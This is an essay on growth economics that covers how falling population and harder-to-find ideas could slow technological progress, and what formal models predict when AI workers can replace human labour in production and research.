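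With λ at 1, returns of 0.38 mean that 1 − φ is about 2.6. The number of researchers grows by 4.2 percent a year, which by itself would raise the growth rate of technology by 4.2 percent, from 1.61 to about 1.68 percent a year. But technology also becomes 1.61 percent more advanced each year, which makes it harder to improve and lowers the growth rate by 2.6 times 1.61, or 4.2 percent. The two effects cancel, so growth stays at 1.61 percent. If technology were growing by 3 percent a year, the second effect would be 7.8 percent, and growth would slow until the two effects cancelled again.

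The speed of this adjustment depends on φ. Jones calculates how long growth would take to fall halfway from 2 percent to a steady rate of 1 percent. If 1 − φ is 3, roughly the estimate for the whole American economy, it takes 14 years. If 1 − φ is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, it takes 203 years. With the economy-wide estimate, growth cannot stay high for long unless research effort keeps growing.

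Suppose research effort stopped growing when technology was growing by 1 percent a year. With 1 − φ at 3, growth would fall to 0.5 percent after 33 years and 0.25 percent after 100. It would never reach zero, and technology would have no upper limit.

### Why growth did not fall as births fell

By this rule, American growth should have slowed in the twentieth century along with population growth. To explain why it did not, Jones divides the 2 percent annual growth of American income per person since 1950 into its sources.

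| Source | Percentage points per year | Why it must end |
|---|---|---|
| Longer schooling | 0.5 | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Workers and other resources in more suitable uses | 0.3 | Eventually everything is in its best use |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
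| Population growth | 0.3 | Only if the population stops growing |

Average schooling in the United States rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, a little under one year per decade. Each additional year raises a worker's output by about 5 percent or slightly more, so the added schooling raised output per worker by about 0.5 percent a year. The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent, mainly because more women took jobs. The figure for better use of resources comes from research on declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let more people do work that suited them. Jones calls this figure very uncertain because another study found that the allocation of resources in manufacturing had worsened.

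That leaves 1 percent a year from new ideas. Jones assumes that returns to research are one-third and that the labor force grew by 1 percent a year, so labor force growth accounts for about 0.3 points. The remaining 0.7 points must come from a rising share of workers doing research. That share would have to grow by 2 percent a year.

The split between the last two rows depends on the assumed returns to research. If those returns were one-half, population growth and the rising research share would each account for 0.5 points. Jones suspects that the usual figures undercount research, because they leave out most of the effort that goes into starting new companies. But schooling, employment and better use of resources account for half of the growth whatever the returns, and none of them can rise forever.

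Schooling has already stopped rising quickly. Since the 1990s, about 85 percent of young Americans have finished high school and about a third have graduated from a four-year college. The share of workers who do research has more room to grow, but if it were 1 percent today and kept growing by 2 percent a year, everyone would be a researcher in about 230 years. Once all these sources of growth have run out, income per person would grow a third as fast as the population, or about 0.3 percent a year if the population still grows by 1 percent.

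Jones thinks it is unlikely that making researchers better could replace adding more of them. Twenty years of education makes a researcher more productive than someone with no schooling, but each new generation starts again from zero. For education alone to sustain exponential growth, a child whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and there is essentially no evidence for this.

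Giving more of the world's talented people a chance to do research would help for longer. If this eventually tripled research effort, and returns were one-third, technology would end up about 44 percent higher, a gain equal to only about 18 years of growth at 2 percent.

### Where population is heading

The UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary of the UN's 2024 projections by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Fertility has fallen from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the rate at which a generation replaces itself when few children die. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade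 earlier.

*Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) projects an earlier and lower population peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). It estimates that world fertility may have fallen to 2.2 or lower in 2026, which could put it below replacement for the first time in history. In its data, which cover more than 200 countries and territories since 1950, fertility was still trending downward in 219 of them, and none showed a clear sign of stabilizing.

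For technology, the size of the population peak matters much less than what happens after it. With returns to research of one-third, a permanent population of 10.3 billion would eventually have technology only about 5 percent better than one of 9 billion. Geruso and Spears, in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, point out that population would keep falling indefinitely at any birth rate below two children for every two adults, and they consider lasting depopulation likely. Several rich countries already have fertility rates below 1.5. If the whole world had a rate of 1.5, each generation would be about 29 percent smaller than the last. With 30 years between generations, population would shrink by about 1.1 percent a year.

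### If the population shrinks

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens to technology if the number of people falls at a constant rate d. Everyone in the model both works and has ideas, and there is no land. Each year, fewer people add to technology, and the additions shrink so quickly that their total is finite. Technology approaches a ceiling of

A₀ · [1 + (1 − φ) · g / (λ · d)]^(1/(1 − φ))

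where A₀ is technology today and g is its current growth rate. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet: income per person stops rising while the population gradually disappears. If φ is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, the ceiling is A₀ · e^(g/d).

The table shows how far income could rise if technology is growing by 1 percent a year when the decline begins, and how many years it takes to get half of the total gain.

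| λ and φ | Ceiling if population falls 1% a year | Years to half the gain | Ceiling if it falls 0.5% a year | Years to half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, φ = −2 | 1.6 times today's income | 49 | 1.9 times | 85 |
| λ = 3/4, φ = −1 | 1.9 times | 73 | 2.5 times | 133 |
| λ = 1, φ = 1 | 2.7 times | 97 | 7.4 times | 252 |

The first two rows use values consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. In those rows, all remaining progress would less than triple incomes, whereas American incomes have grown more than fifteenfold since 1870. Jones's waiting times of 85 to 250 years are the time until half of the gain has arrived. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) describes them as the time until growth reaches zero, but growth only approaches zero.

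In this model, a small difference in birth rates can have a very large effect. A constant population keeps adding ideas and gets richer without limit, though more and more slowly, while a slowly shrinking one eventually stagnates. Jones also models how many children people choose to have. Parents don't consider that their children's ideas would benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. If governments wait too long to correct this, even the best policy may no longer be able to prevent the "Empty Planet" outcome, in which the population shrinks and living standards stagnate.

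Several economists have suggested how income per person could keep growing as the population shrinks. In a 2017 model by Hiroaki Sasaki and Keita Hoshida, it could grow because fewer people would share the same machines. Jones replies that the model assumes that machines never wear out. Machines lose at least 3 percent of their value a year and populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent, so people would have to keep replacing machines and would not end up with ever more of them per person.

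The same argument works better for land, because land does not wear out. With γ at 0.1 and a population shrinking by 1 percent a year, Kremer's production function implies that income per person would grow by 0.1 percent a year even if technology stood still. But the function assumes that land can replace people without limit. Jones asks whether one Robinson Crusoe, alone with all the land on earth, would be extremely rich.

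Urbanization could also delay stagnation if city dwellers have more ideas, but only until nearly everyone lives in a city.

The most serious objection is that a population is unlikely to shrink at the same rate forever. Some groups have many children, such as the ultra-Orthodox in Israel, whose fertility rate has been above seven in recent decades. Suppose that 1 percent of the world belonged to groups that doubled every 25 years, while the rest of the population halved every 70 years. After a century, those groups would make up about 30 percent of a much smaller population, which would already be growing again. This would happen only if their children kept the same customs, and many groups that once had large families no longer do. Jones accepts that the possibility matters, and presents the Empty Planet as what would happen if the decline continued, without forecasting that it will.

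### Is steady growth the normal state?

Over the past 150 years, research effort may have grown just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Jones's accounting supports this explanation by showing where the additional effort came from. The weakness of this explanation is that it requires several unrelated trends, in schooling, employment, discrimination and research, to add up to about 2 percent growth a year for generation after generation. The accounting also begins in 1950, so it does not explain the similar growth of the previous 80 years, when there was much less formal research.

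If growth is instead naturally steady, the coincidence disappears. Almeida and colleagues describe a 2015 study by James Ang and Jakob Madsen of 26 countries between 1870 and 2010. It estimated φ at 0.98, almost exactly the value at which a constant research effort produces constant growth. Ang and Madsen attributed this to researchers spreading out over proportionally more products, as in the models of the late 1990s. Klüppel and Knott (2023) found φ between 1.02 and 1.24 when they measured research productivity directly. They agree that research productivity has fallen across the economy, but suspect that companies have become worse at organizing research. If so, better management could raise growth without more researchers.

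These results disagree with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about −2, partly because the studies count different things as research effort. A φ of 1.24 is hard to believe for the whole economy, because growth should then speed up noticeably even with a constant number of researchers. If φ is 0.98, it is hard to explain why the number of products would have grown exactly as fast as the number of researchers in so many countries for so long.

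Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. If an economy can add to every input, including people and technology, by reinvesting its output, growth almost always speeds up or slows down. Economists get a steady rate only by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Jones proposes population, because living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. But American population growth fell fourfold while income growth barely changed. Roodman therefore allows that the past two centuries may be a temporary departure from acceleration or the beginning of a long slowdown.

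Roodman is right that nothing guarantees steady growth, but acceleration need not return either, because an economy can no longer increase its population by producing more. The view that ideas are getting harder to find best explains the period with good data. Unlike the view that growth is naturally steady, it also predicts that American growth will drift down toward 0.3 percent a year as schooling and the research share level off, or lower if the population shrinks. Growth has been slower since about 2003, as predicted, but two decades is a short time, and the slowdown could be temporary, as the Great Depression was.

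## What do the models predict when AI can do people's work?

Growth in the richest countries stopped speeding up once additional output no longer led to additional people. Davidson models how AI workers could restore this link by defining total labor as the sum of human and AI workers. He treats the number of AI workers the way economists usually treat the stock of machines. Each year the economy spends part of its output on new ones, and some of the old ones wear out. The workforce then grows with output, as it did before 1880, even if the number of people stays the same or falls.

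Other technologies could also have this effect. Davidson mentions artificial wombs and whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain.

One can also think of AI workers as computers that need nobody to operate them. Extra laptops add little once everyone who can use one has one, but another million AI workers could be nearly as useful as the previous million.

### Two ways to get more AI workers

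Suppose a data center has 1,000 chips and each chip runs ten AI workers, for a workforce of 10,000. The owner can double this workforce by buying another 1,000 chips, or by finding software that does the same work with half the computation. Each method can become a feedback loop. In the spending loop, AI workers produce output, and part of that output pays for more chips and robots. In the software loop, AI workers do research that improves AI software, so the same chips can run more AI workers.

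In the software loop, better software lets the same chips run more AI workers, much as better farming let the same land feed more people. This loop needs no new equipment, so it could run much faster than the spending loop, which has to wait for factories to make chips and robots. But a given improvement adds fewer workers when the number of chips is fixed than when the economy can also buy more.

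### Kremer's condition with AI workers

Suppose that AI can do all the work in both production and research. Let X be the number of AI workers, each with the robots and other equipment it needs. Kremer's production function and the research equation become

Y = A · X^(1−γ)

dA/dt = δ · X^λ · A^φ

The model also needs an equation for the number of AI workers. If each costs c a year, and the economy spends a share s of its output on them, then c · X = s · Y, which gives

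X = (s · A / c)^(1/γ)

This is the Malthusian population equation with c/s in place of ȳ. Farmers multiplied until income per person fell to ȳ, and AI workers multiply until output per AI worker falls to c/s. Replacing A in the research equation with (c/s) · X^γ gives the growth rate of the workforce:

(dX/dt) / X = (δ / γ) · (c/s)^(φ−1) · X^(λ − γ(1−φ))

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than γ(1 − φ), the same condition as in Kremer's model. If φ is below 1, cheaper AI workers or more investment raise the growth rate at every size, but neither affects whether growth accelerates.

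Trammell and Korinek, in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), derive the same condition and note that Kremer used this model with people in place of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive it in a different form. Using an estimate of 0.32 for returns to research in the American economy, they find that growth becomes hyperbolic if the inputs that output can buy have a combined exponent above 0.68, which is equivalent to a fixed-input share below 0.32.

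The value of γ differs greatly between farming, full automation, and better software on a fixed number of chips.

| Case | γ | Workers that twice the technology supports | Improvement needed to support twice as many workers | Returns to research needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | one-third | 8 times as many | 26% | above one-third |
| Full automation | 0.1 | about 1,000 times as many | 7% | above 0.1 |
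| Better software on fixed chips | 1 | 2 times as many | 100% | above 1 |

Under full automation, the main inputs that output cannot buy are land and other natural resources. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of output below 5 percent, so a γ of 0.1 is cautious. The factor of 1,000 is so large because better technology raises output, which buys more AI workers, who produce more output, and so on. The workforce stops growing only when natural resources become too scarce for the number of AI workers, which would take a long time with γ at 0.1.

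If only software improves, doubling the number of AI workers that one chip can run (S) just doubles the workforce. The software loop therefore behaves like a farming economy with γ equal to 1.

With returns to research of 0.32, doubling the number of researchers eventually brings a 25 percent improvement. That was just too small for farming, but it is more than three times the 7 percent needed with full automation. This is why Davidson thinks that ideas becoming harder to find would not prevent an AI-driven acceleration. The margin could still disappear if nothing can replace natural resources. Their share of output would then rise as everything else became abundant, and growth would begin to slow when that share passed the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration before then.

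The figure of 0.32 is for the whole economy and is weak evidence about software, where returns may be higher. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that estimates the returns to software research to be above 1. The table shows that the exact value matters a great deal in a software loop where λ is 1 and the first doubling of the workforce takes a year.

| Returns to software research | First four doublings (years) | What happens in the end |
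|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1, 1.19, 1.41, 1.68 | Growth slows down forever without stopping |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Growth is exponential |
| 1.2 | 1, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 | The formula reaches infinity after about 9 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | The formula reaches infinity after about 3.4 years |

The threshold matters less over a few years than in the long run. Even with returns of 0.8, the same chips would run sixteen times as many AI workers after a little over five years.

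### A higher growth rate that does not keep rising

Growth can also jump to a new rate and stay there. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) assumes that technology improves at a fixed pace regardless of the economy's size, so its model contains the spending loop but no feedback from output to research. Hanson chose this assumption to get conservative results. He also assumed that doubling every input, human and machine, raises output by only about 71 percent.

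In Hanson's example, the price of computers halves every two years, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year. While people do most of the work, computers account for only 2 percent of output, and the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once machines can do every job, computers of all kinds account for 27 percent of output. Their falling price directly adds about 9 percentage points to annual growth, general technology adds 1 more, and reinvestment of the extra output multiplies the total by a little more than four. The economy then grows at a continuously compounded rate of 45 percent a year, which is about 57 percent over a full year, and doubles every 18 months.

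If customers still insist on human service in jobs that continue to make up 5 percent of output, the economy doubles every 27 months. This is growth of about 36 percent a year, not far above the threshold for explosive growth.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves as the economy gains experience in producing. Reducing the human share of output from 25 to 24.1 percent then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 percent, growth had no steady rate and kept speeding up. This happened mainly because the values Hanson needed to match ordinary growth had already put the model very close to the point where growth keeps speeding up. Since a fall of one percentage point in the human share is enough to cross that point, the model isn't a reliable guide to how much automation the real economy would need.

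Hanson expected the Malthusian assumption to hold for machines. Companies would keep adding AI workers as long as each earned more than it cost, so the number of AI workers would grow faster than output and each would earn less. Human wages would fall too, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, unless people were willing to pay more for human work. People who owned some of the machines could still become much richer. Trammell and Korinek are less certain about wages. In their review, wages rise or fall depending on how well machines replace people, how scarce natural resources become and which technologies companies choose to develop.

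Erdil and Besiroglu go further than Hanson and assume no technological progress. The economy invests part of its output in AI workers and ordinary machines, and growth depends on the share it invests and the cost of an AI worker. They start from an estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. This much computing cost around $15,000 a year at the hardware prices of the time. At that price, investing a fifth of output would be enough for growth of 30 percent a year.

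The result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the equations give growth of about 6 percent. Hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, a rate that would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that a huge demand for chips would not raise their price.

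More human workers usually mean more customers, so an economy can double by making the same things for twice as many people. An economy that grows by adding AI workers would have to produce more for each person. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would make explosive growth harder if AI did not also speed up research. But they point out that raising everyone in a rich country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

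### When machines can do only some of the work

The condition for full automation assumes that AI workers can do everything. If they can do only some tasks, people must do the rest, and the number of people does not respond to output. Human work then limits growth the way land does.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe a simple case, in which machines receive a constant share α of output and technology improves at a constant rate g. Output per person then grows at

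g / (1 − α)

Better technology raises output, some of the additional output becomes machines, and the machines raise output again. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 1.5 percent when machines' share of output is a third, 2 percent when it is half, and 5 percent when it is four-fifths. Trammell and Korinek calculate that raising the machines' share from 33 to 95 percent, with the remaining 5 percent going to land, would raise growth more than tenfold. Growth settles at a steady rate in all these cases because technology still improves at the same pace.

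If AI also does part of the research, growth can accelerate before automation is complete. Suppose that machines do a share a of the work in both production and research, and leave land aside. The human share of production, 1 − a, takes the place of γ, and research effort rises with X^(aλ) instead of X^λ. The acceleration condition becomes

a · λ / (1 − φ) > 1 − a

With returns to research of 0.32, machines would have to do about 76 percent of the work, or about 82 percent if land's share is 0.1. About a third of output already goes to machines, so reaching either level would mean automating most of what people do now.

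This calculation probably overstates the effect of partial automation, because it assumes that the human share stays the same however cheap everything else becomes. Trammell and Korinek note that labor and machines are complements today, so if one becomes abundant, the economy spends a larger share of its income on the other. As machines made most tasks cheap, a growing share of output would go to the people doing the remaining tasks. The fixed-input share would then rise toward 1, and growth would depend, as Aghion, Jones and Jones put it, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

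Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output would rise in such an economy if machines could do an unlimited amount of work on some tasks and none on the rest. If f is the share of tasks that only people can do, output is higher by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ measures how well one task can make up for another. A value of −1, which they consider plausible, makes this factor 1/f². In that case, each task holds up production in inverse proportion to the amount of work that goes into it. Automating nine-tenths of tasks removes nine-tenths of the delay. Everyone can then work on the remaining tenth, where ten times as many people reduce the delay to a tenth again, so output rises a hundredfold.

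The same formula shows how fast output would grow if machines took over another 1 percent of all tasks every year.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Output compared with no automation | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 times | 2% |
| 50% | 4 times | 4% |
| 25% | 16 times | 9% |
| 10% | 100 times | 23% |
| 5% | 400 times | 56% |

In the models, growth passes 30 percent a year only when AI does nearly all the work and people do about 8 percent of tasks. Automating half of all tasks frees people to work on the other half, but the tasks that still need people limit output until the last few are automated. Modest growth during the early stages of automation is therefore poor evidence that growth will stay modest.

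If automation stops partway, it stops raising output. A hundredfold gain would average 30 percent a year only if it arrived within about 18 years, and 12 percent if it took 40. The early gains would also be smaller than the table implies, because machines cannot do an unlimited amount of work on any task. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million AI workers if each needed as much computing as a human brain.

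Automation might not stop partway, however. Trammell and Korinek point out that when technology improves, wages rise while the cost of a robot, measured in goods, stays the same. So if a machine can do a job, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to use, however expensive it is.

### Automating only production, or only research

AI may become good at research well before it can run factories, or the other way round. Automating production alone would bring back the spending loop. If natural resources put no limit on output and technology keeps improving at a constant rate, the growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year. This is double-exponential growth, as in Lee's model. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. With a fixed resource share of 5 percent, growth instead settles at about 20 times the rate of technological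 improvement.

Automating research alone has much weaker effects if the returns to research are as low as in the American economy. Production still needs people, so output and the number of AI researchers it can pay for rise only in proportion to technology. γ is therefore 1, as in the software loop, and growth explodes only if the returns to research exceed 1. With returns of one-third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology would grow by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33.

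The immediate effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Research could therefore speed up greatly for some time before the need for people to make the chips held it back. If AI researchers worked out how to automate factories in that time, the speedup could lead to full automation and a lasting acceleration.

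Some models don't predict even a temporary burst of growth. In models of creative destruction, a company invents something because it expects to profit until a competitor improves on it. If AI made inventions come faster, each would be profitable for a shorter time, and companies might invest less in finding them. Growth in these models isn't limited by a shortage of researchers, so adding AI researchers may do little to raise it.

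### Several fields of research at once

Progress or automation in one research field can also make research in others more productive. Better chips let researchers test more software, and better software can help engineers design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors linked in this way, along with the economic feedback in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

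Two loops that are too weak on their own can produce an explosion together. Suppose that AI does all software research, with returns of 0.8, and 5 percent of chip research, with returns of about 5, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. If the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent, software eventually becomes 0.8 percent better. Chip research effort rises by only 0.05 percent, but with returns of 5, chips become 0.25 percent better. The number of AI workers depends on both, so it eventually rises by a further 1.05 percent. This is larger than the original 1 percent, so each round of growth leads to a larger one. The increase is greater still if additional AI workers also raise output, and with it spending on chips.

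In this example, software alone falls short of the threshold of 1, but adding a little automation in a field with high returns is enough to reach it. The returns figure of 5 may be too high, though. Trammell and Korinek note that it holds only if the chip industry gained nothing from discoveries in other industries.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5 percent automated, it reached a singularity, a date at which the formula goes to infinity, within six years. In practice, if those trends continued, growth would become extremely fast within a few years of AI taking over software research, even if people still did most of the research elsewhere.

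The 5 percent figure is far below the earlier calculation, in which machines had to do about three-quarters of all work, mainly because that calculation used returns to research of 0.32 for everything. AI research takes place in software and chips, where returns appear to be much higher. However, explosive progress in those fields would not by itself make houses or hospital care much cheaper. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with such bottlenecks if other tasks are automated fast enough, so even in their model the acceleration depends on AI spreading well beyond software.

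### How likely the models' proponents think it is

In 2021, Davidson put the chance above 30 percent that this century would bring AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in making goods, doing research and putting new technologies to use. Davidson put the chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth above one-third, so the chance of both happening is more than 10 percent. Davidson also gave a chance of about 25 percent that income per person in the richest countries would keep growing at 2 percent a year until 2100.

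Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warned against high confidence in this estimate because it relies on economic models in conditions where nobody has tested them.

Davidson's estimate and theirs come from nearly the same models, so their agreement is not independent evidence that full automation could cause explosive growth. In these models, explosive growth follows almost automatically once output can buy workers that do everything people do. The estimated odds therefore depend mainly on judgments made outside the models about how soon AI will be able to do nearly all kinds of work, and whether regulation, scarce resources or slow investment would hold growth back.

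## Can AI workers replace people as a source of ideas?

The models in the last section count an AI worker as one more researcher and use Kremer's assumption that each additional person is another independent chance of an invention. For AI workers, this holds only if they can have new ideas at all, if large numbers can make up for any lack of ability, and if they don't all think of the same thing. People also buy what others invent, and AI workers have no wants of their own to spend money on.

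### New ideas in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can have new ideas comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992–2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but by the end Claude was far ahead of him.

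In djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight.

In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Many of the proofs combine existing methods. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the most striking paper, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two known methods compatible. The solutions to two problems with almost nothing in common both use a technique from the work of the mathematician Roman Sauer, who called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Human inventors also work largely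 by combining what others have found, so these proofs count as new ideas by the standard we apply to people.

AI's contribution is harder to judge when people may have suggested the method. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working nonstop for a century. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did a great deal of work on an approach that people had found.

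People also posed the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in September that AI was using up good open problems faster than anyone was finding new ones. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as the value of some distant digit of pi, but very few lead to further insights (Tao, 2026). In the research equation, a shortage of fruitful problems would lower φ, because every solved problem would leave fewer worth solving. AI workers could avoid this only if they also became good at finding problems.

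### Ideas that need experiments

A computer can check a mathematical proof cheaply, but most sciences and industries need experiments to test ideas. Suppose one idea in a hundred is right. Finding a correct idea then costs about $100 if each test costs $1, and about $100 million if each test is a $1 million experiment. Additional AI workers reduce the $100 million cost only if they guess better or make experiments cheaper.

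In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for faster progress in public records up to August 2026. The clearest speedup was in finding software security flaws. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, even before the autumn results. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithm efficiency, although improvements to algorithms are also easy to check.

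Rapid discovery therefore takes more than results that are easy to check. METR suggests that companies may have spent much more on finding security flaws than on improving algorithms, or that AI companies are keeping better algorithms secret.

The number of useful discoveries may also grow more slowly than the total. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly listed security flaws rose by 45 percent over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 percent. Some of the difference may be delay, since attackers often take months to use a flaw. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some uses to appear once mathematicians understand the new methods. Usefulness matters because the ideas feedback loop depends on ideas that raise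 output. The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that AI can have new ideas, but much weaker evidence about how quickly it could improve farms, factories or medicine.

In fields that need experiments, a proposal can look original and still fail. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a 2025 study in which researchers carried out ideas from people and from language models. Ideas that had seemed highly novel as proposals did not hold up when tried. Newer models may do better, but nobody can tell from the proposals alone.

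### Quality and numbers

The research equation implies that enough weak researchers can always do the work of a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

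Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Better efficiency is like having more AI workers, but extra workers are no help with a task that AI can't do. Even with unlimited AI labor, research cannot exceed

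L / f^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how well one task can make up for another. This is the same limit that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated for the whole economy. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, so halving f raises the limit about sixfold.

Suppose that total research effort so far doubles. For AI progress to keep speeding up with fixed chips and staff, two things must happen:

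- Efficiency more than doubles, so that the same chips do more than twice as much AI research work.
- The limit set by the remaining human tasks also more than doubles.

If only efficiency improves fast enough, progress is limited by how quickly people finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves fast enough, the same amount of AI labor is spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli measures each condition by a return to research, which must be above 1.

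| Condition | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

The efficiency estimate compares how fast the computing needed for a given task has fallen, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast research staff at leading AI companies has grown, about 2.4-fold a year. The capability estimate uses METR's measure of the longest tasks AI completes with a 50 percent success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

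The 49 percent is the share of simulations in which both conditions held when Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, not a probability. Estimates of efficiency growth alone differ more than tenfold. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, which is a firmer result. In the estimates, AI progress is more likely to stall because the chips cannot run enough AI workers than because those workers cannot do the tasks, although Tadepalli's initial objection was that more workers cannot replace ability.

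However, the model does not fully answer the objection about Radford. Within each task, it still treats brilliant work as equivalent to adequate work done at lower cost. That may be reasonable for writing code, but it is much less so for choosing a research direction, where a hundred mediocre choices may be worth less than one good one.

This simplification could also make the model too pessimistic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that models that multiply chips by efficiency describe a "labour explosion," in which the amount of AI work grows but AI does not become more intelligent. This makes them something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. A larger human population is more likely to include an exceptional inventor, as William Petty thought, but most people remain ordinary, whereas a company can replace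 all its AI workers with a better model at once.

### Copies that think alike

Suppose one attempt solves 6 percent of a set of problems. If attempts are independent, ten of them together solve 46 percent, but if every copy of a model fails on the same problems, ten attempts still solve 6 percent.

Language models tend to give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes models that repeat both themselves and one another. In its best-known example, models asked about time nearly always gave one of two metaphors. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found more variety, although about 80 percent of the answers they collected from newer models still compared time to a river. They object that the original study never collected human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of people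 might have given similar answers too.

Studies that compare AI with people mostly find that AI's ideas are less varied. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents write 219,655 research ideas. These ideas were more alike than human papers in the same fields, and they stayed closer to the papers the agents started from than later human research did.

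Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted the ideas by fitness goal, the need the product meets and the form it takes, then counted the different combinations. Their figures show how much variety extra people or AI sessions add.

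| Source of ideas | Combinations from a group of 10 | Combinations from all 99 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 208 | 3.5 times |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 89 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-4o, each session playing a different ordinary person | 57 | 208 | 3.6 times |

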